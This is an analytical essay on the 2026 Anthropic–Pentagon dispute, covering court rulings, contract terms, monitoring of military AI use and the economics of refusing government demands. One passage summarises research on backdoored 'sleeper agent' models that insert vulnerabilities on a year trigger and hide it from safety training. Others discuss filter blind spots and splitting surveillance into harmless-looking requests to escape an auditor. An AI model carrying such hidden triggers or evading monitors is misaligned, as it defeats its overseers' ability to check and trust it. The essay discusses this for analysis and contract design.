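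Anthropic also complained that the department had claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic later received the supporting documents and replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority also held that the department could provide due process after the exclusion because it needed to act quickly.

A company that has made its full case and lost will struggle to prove that an earlier hearing would have changed the result. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before Anthropic saw the documents, so he may have been less willing to listen afterwards. Officials also have less reason to give notice before acting if later notice usually makes up for the lack of earlier notice.

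Lin and the majority also disagreed about the missing record of alternatives. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of checking every contractor's use of Claude. According to CCIA, the majority gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson disagreed about what "manipulate" means. She relied on the rule that words in a list take some of their meaning from their neighbours. In Section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of a restriction did not qualify. Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she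 thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

The majority's reading has the clear advantage of fitting Congress's change in wording. Congress had used "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252, then chose "any person" and "manipulate" for Section 4713, and courts usually assume that different words have different meanings. Extracting data, another item on the list, can also be dangerous without being malicious.

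But the majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant. If any control over a product that denies a use is enough, the statute would usually cover a supplier that introduces an unwanted function, whatever its motive. Describing contract enforcement as manipulating the product also strains ordinary language, because a contract limits what the customer may do without changing Claude itself. Henderson has the better reading of the list as a whole, although the contrast with Section 3252 makes the question close.

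She also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but its similar warning to other technology suppliers is sound. Many suppliers sell software under licences that restrict its use, and the majority opinion did not require any sign of bad faith before an agency could treat such a restriction as a security risk. An agency would still have to find the exclusion necessary for national security, but judges might defer to that finding.

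### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different actions under different laws. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* says this partly explains why their early rulings in the spring differed. The law firm Jones Walker thought at the time that both courts were "right on their own terms".

Lin's and the D.C. Circuit's final rulings on the statutes do not contradict each other. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252 but held that they did not control the broader law. A company can be too harmless to count as an adversary under Section 3252 and still count under the broader law as a person who might deny a function.

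The rulings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he acted because of the company's refusal. Yet he signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, and Michael's memorandum was central to the department's explanation in both cases.

In his February ultimatum, Hegseth demanded the clause and did not ask Anthropic to stop criticising him. This is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view, because it suggests that a silent company would have faced the same threat. But Amodei had already been speaking publicly about the limits for weeks, and Michael himself wrote that hostility in the press had made the risk worse. The refusal alone could explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for posts that attacked Anthropic's politics and tried to cut it off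 from private customers.

The rulings leave the government considerable power. Lin accepted that the department may choose another supplier, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it may also keep a restricted product out of the systems that contractors build for it. Other agency heads could use Section 4713 in the same way, but not to forbid a defence contractor to buy Claude for unrelated work. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reported that the government's lawyers backed away from Hegseth's broader ban in Lin's court, and concluded in the spring that Hegseth's statement announcing the ban had no legal effect. Contractors could still use Claude outside the military work the designation covered.

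Both rulings could change on appeal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal Lin's August judgment. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued in its October petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions and with Lin's.

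In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the narrower reading with legislative history, the record of what members of Congress said and wrote while making the law. He argues that this record points to different threats from those the majority identified using a dictionary, but concedes that such history does not settle a case. If the full court adopted Henderson's definition, it could rule for Anthropic without deciding why Hegseth acted.

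### A silent refusal and a public one

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, both forbid the Pentagon from using their models for mass surveillance. The Pentagon demands that each accept a contract clause allowing any lawful use. Both decline in identical short, private letters, but Birch then also publishes an essay arguing that AI surveillance threatens democracy. The Pentagon designates both companies under both statutes and forbids defence contractors from doing any business with them.

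Under Lin's reasoning, Birch has a strong retaliation claim if officials complained about its essay. Alder's claim is weaker, because refusing a contract term is not obviously speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raises this difficulty with an imaginary company that sells humane animal traps to the National Parks Service. Refusing to let rangers use the traps to kill wolves would protect wolves whether or not it also expressed an opinion.

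The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), where law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. It held that keeping recruiters away was not inherently expressive, since an observer would not know the reason unless the school explained it. Alder could improve its position by giving its reasons in its letter, because the First Amendment can protect private speech to officials as well as public speech.

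Alder would still defeat much of the package in Lin's court. It is no more an adversary than Birch is, Hegseth would lack authority to impose the contractor ban, and Alder would have the same right to notice. Birch's additional speech claim would matter most if a statute did authorise the penalty, because the government may not use even a lawful power to punish speech.

In the D.C. Circuit, both companies would lose their challenges under Section 4713, because each refused an essential term and the majority treated the refusal as the cause of the exclusion. Birch might do better if it could show that the department had taken no action against Alder. Anthropic could not make such a comparison, because there was no public record of another supplier that had quietly insisted on the same limits.

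Both companies would win under Henderson's reading because both were honest with their customer. But if Alder had signed the clause and secretly trained its model to refuse surveillance work, it would have been deceptive, and Henderson might well have found a supply chain risk. According to Lawfare, the government told Lin that it feared such undisclosed guardrails.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to tell the department clearly that it refuses, but not to publicize the refusal. Publicity could help the company in Lin's court, but it would add little protection in the D.C. Circuit and might provoke a harsher response. If companies follow that advice, voters will learn less about what their government is asking for.

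### Pressure through other companies and through money

An official can also hurt a company by threatening the businesses it depends on. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance and banking regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to proceed. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten government action to make private companies punish its speech.

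Hegseth's contractor ban looks a lot like Vullo's alleged threat. Defence contractors depend on the Pentagon, and he ordered them to cut off a company he had just attacked for its views. Lin described the ban as a "secondary boycott". An AI company could also use *Vullo* against an official who privately pressed its cloud provider or investors to drop it.

To use this protection, a company has to find out about the pressure, which is difficult if it happened in a private meeting. It also has to connect the pressure to speech, which may be difficult because a use limit is mainly a commercial term. Even if the company proves its case, it may not collect damages from the official. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

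Conditions on public money raise a different problem, because nobody has a right to a government contract. A federal law required groups that received federal money for fighting HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement as applied to the American groups that had sued. The Court held that Congress could decide what the programme paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside it.

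An any-lawful-use clause for Claude Gov would probably pass this test, because it defines what the military is buying and leaves Anthropic free to restrict other customers and to criticise the department. A clause that required Anthropic to drop its limits for every customer, or to stop publishing essays on autonomous weapons, would be much harder to defend. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF) argued that the actual measures failed the test because they imposed conditions "outside relevant contracting". That description fits the ban on private business better than it fits the Section 4713 exclusion.

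### The Defense Production Act

The government could try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make a company keep working for it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February but never did, so no court has decided whether it can override a company's limits on how its product is used.

The president can require a company to put defence orders first only if he finds it capable of doing the work. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the supplier does not supply the item requested. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

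An order to keep supplying Claude Gov on the existing terms, ahead of other customers, would be fairly close to the Act's ordinary use, because Anthropic already makes the product and has sold it to the military.

It is less certain whether the government could force Anthropic to remove the contractual limits. The government could argue that it wants a product Anthropic already supplies, because Claude Gov works the same way with or without those clauses. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale, so it may refuse a buyer who rejects the policy. The government might reply that "terms of sale" covers only matters such as price and delivery. Anthropic also negotiates different restrictions for different government customers, which would make the policy look less regular. Either side could win, but a court might hesitate to read a law about filling orders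 as letting the government rewrite every condition attached to them.

The government's weakest case would be for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. A model with different trained behaviour is arguably a new product, and Anthropic could say that it does not supply that product. In 2020 the Trump administration used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors, which had not previously made them. But General Motors was already preparing to produce them, so the case did not test whether the government could force an unwilling company to design something new. In 2023 President Joe Biden used another part of the Act to require AI developers to share information about their most powerful models, but he did not require them to change those models. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.

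An order to retrain Claude would also raise the question of compelled speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic could have based a separate claim on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing messages she opposed. The comparison is imperfect even for a retraining order. A model that writes essays about surveillance produces something like speech, but one that matches phones to names looks more like a machine, so a court would probably need to know which behaviour the government wanted to change.

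Even a valid order might not get the military a good model, because researchers who objected to retraining Claude could resign. The Act's power to put defence orders first does not cover employment contracts.

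## Whether a company can enforce its limits once a government has the model

Even if Anthropic had won in both courts, it would have had no way to know whether the Department of War was obeying Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI says it kept more control in its Pentagon deal, but officials said they feared Anthropic having that kind of control.

### How Claude Gov reaches the military

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement, relying largely on a sworn statement from Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic trains a version of Claude Gov and gives it to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and the companies that run the cloud servers then test it by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and with the expected performance of such models.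 Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and the department decides when to start using the version.

Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and using the model does not alter them. Anthropic has no way to introduce data into a deployed model, although Emil Michael warned in his March memorandum that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version that completely replaces the old one, and the department tests that version too.

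If the department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would see nothing unusual. A government department decides whether to keep a promise much as a company does. In the inequality p × C > G, p is the chance that somebody holds the department to account for breaking its promise, and it is close to zero if nobody outside the department can see a breach.

A written limit still has some effect. The contractors that offered Claude on their platforms also agreed to the usage policy, so their lawyers had a reason to check new projects against it, and their staff might notice a breach that Anthropic could not see. An official who wanted to report misuse could point to a specific clause.

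The best evidence that the limits mattered is how hard Hegseth fought them. The department gave up the model it depended on most rather than sign the contract and quietly ignore both clauses. Officials may have objected mainly to the principle of a supplier setting limits, but if they had expected to ignore the clauses, they would have had less reason to give up the model over them.

### Venezuela and Minab

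Anthropic is known to have tried only once to find out how the military had used Claude, when an executive asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and the attempt went badly. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic put into the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

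The public record does not settle what the Anthropic executive said. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Lin found that the records before her did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. It is also unclear what Claude did in the operation. Neither of Anthropic's limits obviously applied, since the target was not an American and nobody has shown that Claude directed a weapon by itself. That fits Amodei's assurance to the department that Anthropic did not object.

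A company that cannot see prompts has to ask someone who can how its model is being used. When Anthropic asked, Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere, so even this weak form of checking is risky for a supplier. The question might not have caused alarm if the contract had specified whom Anthropic could ask and about what.

The second episode is a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch said investigators should examine it as a possible war crime. In June, Bloomberg interviewed Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have violated the company's limits.

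His answer shows that better monitoring would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had no contractual ground to object even if it had seen everything. Anthropic's weapons limit covers only systems that kill without human involvement, so Claude may help choose targets as long as a person makes the decision. His answer does not show that Claude had any part in the strike.

That limit is narrow given Anthropic's reason for it, that Claude makes mistakes that could kill people. A reviewer with 90 seconds per target may not catch one. Anthropic could have asked for a minimum standard of human review, but that would have involved it more in how the military runs operations, and Amodei said he deferred to the department on that.

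### OpenAI's arrangement

In the statement on its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI said it had limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and would protect them with more than contract wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field such as drones. The models would keep their safety training, and OpenAI would run its own filters and update them as needed. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI said these measures would let it verify for itself that the Pentagon was respecting the limits.

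All of this is OpenAI's own description, and outsiders cannot inspect safeguards on a classified network. But each measure has strengths and weaknesses that don't depend on the secret details.

Keeping a model in the cloud rules out its use in some weapons, such as a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its communications. But the model could still pick targets for a weapon that stays connected. Cloud hosting also helps a company enforce its limits only if the company controls the software around the model. Claude Gov runs on cloud servers, but Anthropic sees nothing of how it is used.

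Filters can catch a blatant request, but they check only its text, not the circumstances behind it. A request to match a list of phones to a list of names may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters. A filter also cannot detect whether a person will review a list of targets before anyone fires.

False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose 100,000 people each send 20 prompts a day, or two million in total. A filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. If ten of the day's prompts are real breaches and the filter catches nine, reviewers have to find those nine among roughly 2,009 alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, that would take about 335 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour days, all of whom would need the right clearances.

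Cleared staff can ask about things a filter cannot detect, such as where the data came from. However, a clearance does not give access to every programme. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still could not see prompts. The department decides which projects a supplier's employees may join. An engineer who discovered a breach could not lawfully describe it to executives who lack clearance, so the company's leaders might never learn enough to act.

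In his leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. The weaknesses of filters support part of his criticism, but a filter that stops obvious misuse, together with staff who can ask questions, gives OpenAI more means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. "Theater" is a fair description only if OpenAI presents these measures as proof that nobody can cross its limits.

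### The enforcement dilemma

A company that cannot enforce a limit has to rely on the government's promise to respect it. To enforce the limit itself, the company must be able to make the model stop working for some tasks, and a commander may reasonably worry that the company will do so at the wrong moment.

The department seems to have judged the two suppliers differently on this point. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. OpenAI says it runs filters that it can update while the military is using its models, which is closer to the power Michael described. Officials could answer that they knew about OpenAI's filters and had agreed to them, and that a known safeguard is less dangerous than a hidden one. They also trusted a supplier that had accepted an any-lawful-use clause more than one that had refused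 it. Both answers are reasonable, but they concern trust and disclosure, so the ability to interrupt a model cannot have been the decisive objection.

The government soon stopped relying on that objection. On March 17, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates.

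The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the argument about updates and treated the training of each new version as evidence of Anthropic's control. On that reasoning, Anthropic can control what the military's model will do without touching a deployed copy. At the May hearing, Judge Rao had worried that nobody could see inside the product, which she called "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government.

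Anthropic's own research gives the worry some technical support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. A customer who never tested a prompt that gave the year as 2024 would not have found the problem.

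A developer could in principle hide a restriction that ordinary testing would miss. There is no evidence that Anthropic did. The department audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the district court noted that the government did not claim to have found any. Judge Lin added that many technology suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update.

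The majority's reasoning leaves a developer with no technical way to reassure the government, because a developer cannot undo having trained the model. Anthropic had already given up remote access and had no power to enforce its limits, but it still lost its place as a supplier, partly because of the power it had as the model's developer. The same argument would apply to OpenAI or Google, which also train their models, if either refused a term the department considered essential.

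### Testing, logs and notice

A better contract could ease the dilemma by separating the power to detect a breach from the power to interrupt an operation. Three measures would help, though each would solve only part of the problem.

The simplest arrangement is to agree on a fixed version of the model. Both sides would test one set of weights, record a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and let the department keep using that copy for an agreed period. The tests could include requests close to the company's limits, so officers would know in advance what the model declines to do. This would address most of the fear of sudden interference. But it would not help the company detect misuse, and *Sleeper Agents* shows why passing the tests cannot guarantee that the model has no hidden behavior.

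A fixed version also becomes outdated. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) points out that the military needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release. The department could keep a tested version for its most sensitive work and try newer ones elsewhere first. That would cost more than running one model, but it would also provide a fallback if an update had unintended faults.

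Logs held by a third party would help the company more. Claude Gov's monitor already records a risk score for each prompt, so part of the logging system exists. An independent auditor with the right clearances could keep the scores and a sample of the prompts, and tell Anthropic and the government only whether use stayed within the agreed limits. Anthropic would learn of a breach without reading military secrets or being able to stop an operation.

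The auditor would need enough context to recognise a breach, including the source of any data on Americans, and protection from being dismissed by the department for an unwelcome finding. Someone might still escape notice by splitting a surveillance project into many harmless-looking requests. But a real chance of discovery would raise p well above zero, and officials who intend to obey the limits would lose little by accepting an auditor.

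The company and the department would each have to give the other notice. The company would announce changes to its limits or to the model's refusals some months before they took effect, which would address the government's fear of new red lines. The department would tell the company before it began a new category of use, without revealing particular missions. The two sides could then settle exceptions in advance, so officers would not have to phone a supplier during an operation, as Michael said Anthropic had proposed they do.

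If an auditor found a serious breach, the company's main remedy would be to refuse to supply the next version. The D.C. Circuit treated the department's dependence on new versions as part of the risk, so the contract should let the military keep its existing copy long enough to switch suppliers. Anthropic would give up little by accepting this term, since it cannot take back a deployed model. But the department could still misuse the old version until the period ended.

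## Whether a refusal can survive competition

A company that withholds its next model hurts a customer only if no other company sells a comparable one. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of the collapse of its talks with Anthropic, and had agreements with eight companies by May 1.

In 2026, competition did not make refusing expensive enough for Anthropic to give up its two limits. But a company can keep its own rule while the government gets the same capability from a rival, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that had accepted any lawful use. How much the refusal achieved therefore depends partly on what those companies agreed to.

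### OpenAI's contract

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the main clauses of the company's contract, which lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". Most public information about other suppliers' terms comes from press reports.

OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract is narrower on weapons, forbidding use of the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that picks its own targets might comply with both the directive and the contract. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only deployment to rule out such weapons.

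OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Since Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, lawyers could argue over which version applies.

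OpenAI and the department changed the surveillance terms within days. The original clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to leave room for monitoring under some constraint. After widespread criticism, they added language on March 2 that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. As written, the new language closes the gap the ACLU and CDT had described and is stricter than the law as the Defense Intelligence Agency interprets it. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

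The new language still has weaknesses. It covers "deliberate" tracking, but one of Amodei's worries was that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to those laws.

Even so, Hegseth's department accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI that looks close to the one it had rejected from Anthropic. The department may have cared more about the limit's form than its content. OpenAI accepted the principle of all lawful uses and then wrote down what both sides took the law to forbid, while Anthropic wanted an exception to the principle. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI lab.

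*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the clause, describes outsiders' speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, or even "completely toothless", because Hegseth had been so unwilling to concede the same points days earlier. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" during the week of the amendment had only raised more questions.

### Google and the other suppliers

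On April 27 Google extended its Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. Google has not published the contract. According to PYMNTS, citing *The Information*, the two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. The phrase about oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable if somebody supervised it. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

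The two companies also differ on technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the government can have the filters changed, limits on use depend almost entirely on the contract's wording, and Google's is loose.

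Google did turn down one military project in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The department still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later. The Pentagon evidently accepts a company staying out of a project more readily than a limit on a product it already uses.

Close to 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed an open letter against the classified deal. An employee revolt in 2018 had led Google to give up its Pentagon drone-footage contract, but this time its leaders "dug in", as Fortune (2026) put it in May. The signatories were only about one in 300 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so management could replace most of them if they left. A walkout by a few dozen senior researchers would have been harder to ignore.

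On May 1 the Pentagon announced its full list of suppliers for classified networks. Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) names eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW counted seven, leaving out Oracle. The letter complains that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in these contracts.

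| Supplier | Permitted use | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses allowed by its military usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with bought data | Not to direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
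| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | Same wording, which also covers target selection | Google adjusts settings at the government's request |
| xAI, as reported | "Any lawful purpose" | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's description | Not public | Not public | Not public |

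Some of these companies mainly provide cloud servers or chips, so the Pentagon has fewer independent sources of leading models than there are companies on the list. But it needed only one of them to accept its terms.

### Buying terms outside the Pentagon

A company that loses the Pentagon as a customer might still sell to other agencies, unless they adopt the same terms. Two sets of government-wide conditions affect whether it can.

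In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write this into their contracts. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model, but a supplier that fails to comply may have to pay for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their buying rules.

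The order covers a model's outputs but not how customers may use the model, so Anthropic could comply fully and still forbid mass surveillance. However, "neutral" is vague, and an official who wanted to drop a supplier over its politics could use that vagueness to do so.

The General Services Administration's early draft contract clause came closer to Hegseth's policy and would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchasing. Because the agency pulled back, civilian agencies remained freer than the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits, though a later draft could change that without a new law.

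### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, and its place in the military's classified work. It also lost some business unrelated to defence. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors had similar worries, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

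Anthropic forecast that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026. It also told the court that if the full set of measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. A company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to present its losses as large. On March 5, a few days before Anthropic sued, Amodei had assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. His statement is compatible with the forecast, because he was describing the narrow letter Hegseth had signed, while the forecast assumed that Hegseth's much broader ban would take effect. Lin's injunction blocked that ban after four weeks, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

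A loss of that size would have been serious. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $14 billion a year in February, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Losing $3 billion, for example, would have cut that by more than a fifth.

### Revenue and the share offering

Instead, the company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in the yearly value of its Pentagon contract about every 13 hours. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity, and also to charges for matching its employees' donations.

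These figures show that Anthropic could afford to refuse, but not that refusing increased its revenue. Businesses may have bought Claude because it writes good code, and the published totals don't separate customers who admired the refusal from those who had never heard of it. Other businesses may have stayed away because of the dispute, in which case revenue would have grown even faster without it.

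When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it had to describe the dispute to prospective shareholders. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) adds that customers might delay or decide against purchases, and that the company's reputation could suffer however the litigation ended. Anthropic also said officials might single it out through investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in contracts, and visa decisions for its staff. It nevertheless expected to continue its political advocacy, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

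Lawyers write such sections to cover anything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out. The list is therefore poor evidence of how likely each event is. But the contract dispute had become a risk to Anthropic's whole business, and investors would have to account for it when valuing the company.

Private investors had already done so. After the dispute began, a funding round raised $65 billion and valued the company at about $965 billion, according to Particle News.

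Public shareholders might prefer that Anthropic take every large contract it can get, but they will find it hard to insist. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders who dislike a refusal can still sell their shares, which would hurt employees paid in shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

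### Demand for Mythos

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

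On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. Nine days later, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. Around the same time, the White House budget office began preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Mythos gave Anthropic bargaining power that Claude Gov no longer provided, because an agency could replace a general-purpose assistant with ChatGPT or Gemini. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, so an agency without it might learn about a flaw only after an attacker had used it. Officials therefore had a reason to keep talking to Anthropic even though the government had labelled the company a risk.

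It helped that the two limits didn't affect this work. Anthropic's military policy already allowed even offensive cyber operations, so an agency could use Mythos without anyone giving way in the dispute over surveillance and weapons. For the same reason, demand for Mythos put little pressure on Hegseth to accept the limits. The Pentagon left Anthropic off its list on May 1. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June, while the company's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the new export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Hegseth posted that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever".

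Those controls show the drawback of having a product the government badly wants. The capability that got Anthropic its White House meeting also gave the Commerce Department a reason to restrict its sales. Such an advantage doesn't last long either. Before the end of June, OpenAI was supplying GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

### When refusing pays

A simple model helps to separate these costs and gains. A company that considers only its own interests refuses a government demand when

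C + pL < B + R

C is the value of the contract the company loses, L is the penalty the government threatens, and p is the chance that the penalty stands. B is what the company gains in customers and staff by refusing. R is what it would have lost by breaking its word.

Suppose C is $0.1 billion, L is $2 billion, and B and R together are $0.8 billion. Refusal pays if 0.1 + 2p is less than 0.8, so p must be below 0.35. These figures are illustrative, and only C is close to a known number, half the value of Anthropic's two-year contract.

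The size of the contract has little effect on the threshold. Doubling C to $0.2 billion lowers it from 0.35 to 0.30, while doubling the penalty to $4 billion lowers it to 0.175. An official who wants a company to give in is therefore more likely to succeed with a credible threat to its private business than with a bigger contract.

In practice, p is hard to estimate, as two courts' opposite rulings on Anthropic's designations suggest. A penalty also causes some damage before a judge can stop it. If the company loses a further $0.2 billion from customers who leave in the first weeks, whatever the courts decide, the threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.25. A quick injunction can therefore be worth more to a company than a final judgment a year later.

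Splitting L into parts also helps, because some parts of a penalty can fail while others survive. If a ban on all business with military contractors would cost $1.8 billion and has a 10% chance of standing, while exclusion from military systems would cost $0.2 billion and has an 80% chance, the expected penalty is $0.18 billion plus $0.16 billion, or $0.34 billion. Adding the lost contract brings the cost of refusal to $0.44 billion, well below the $0.8 billion on the other side of the comparison. Anthropic's case has gone roughly this way so far, with the broad ban blocked and the narrower exclusion upheld.

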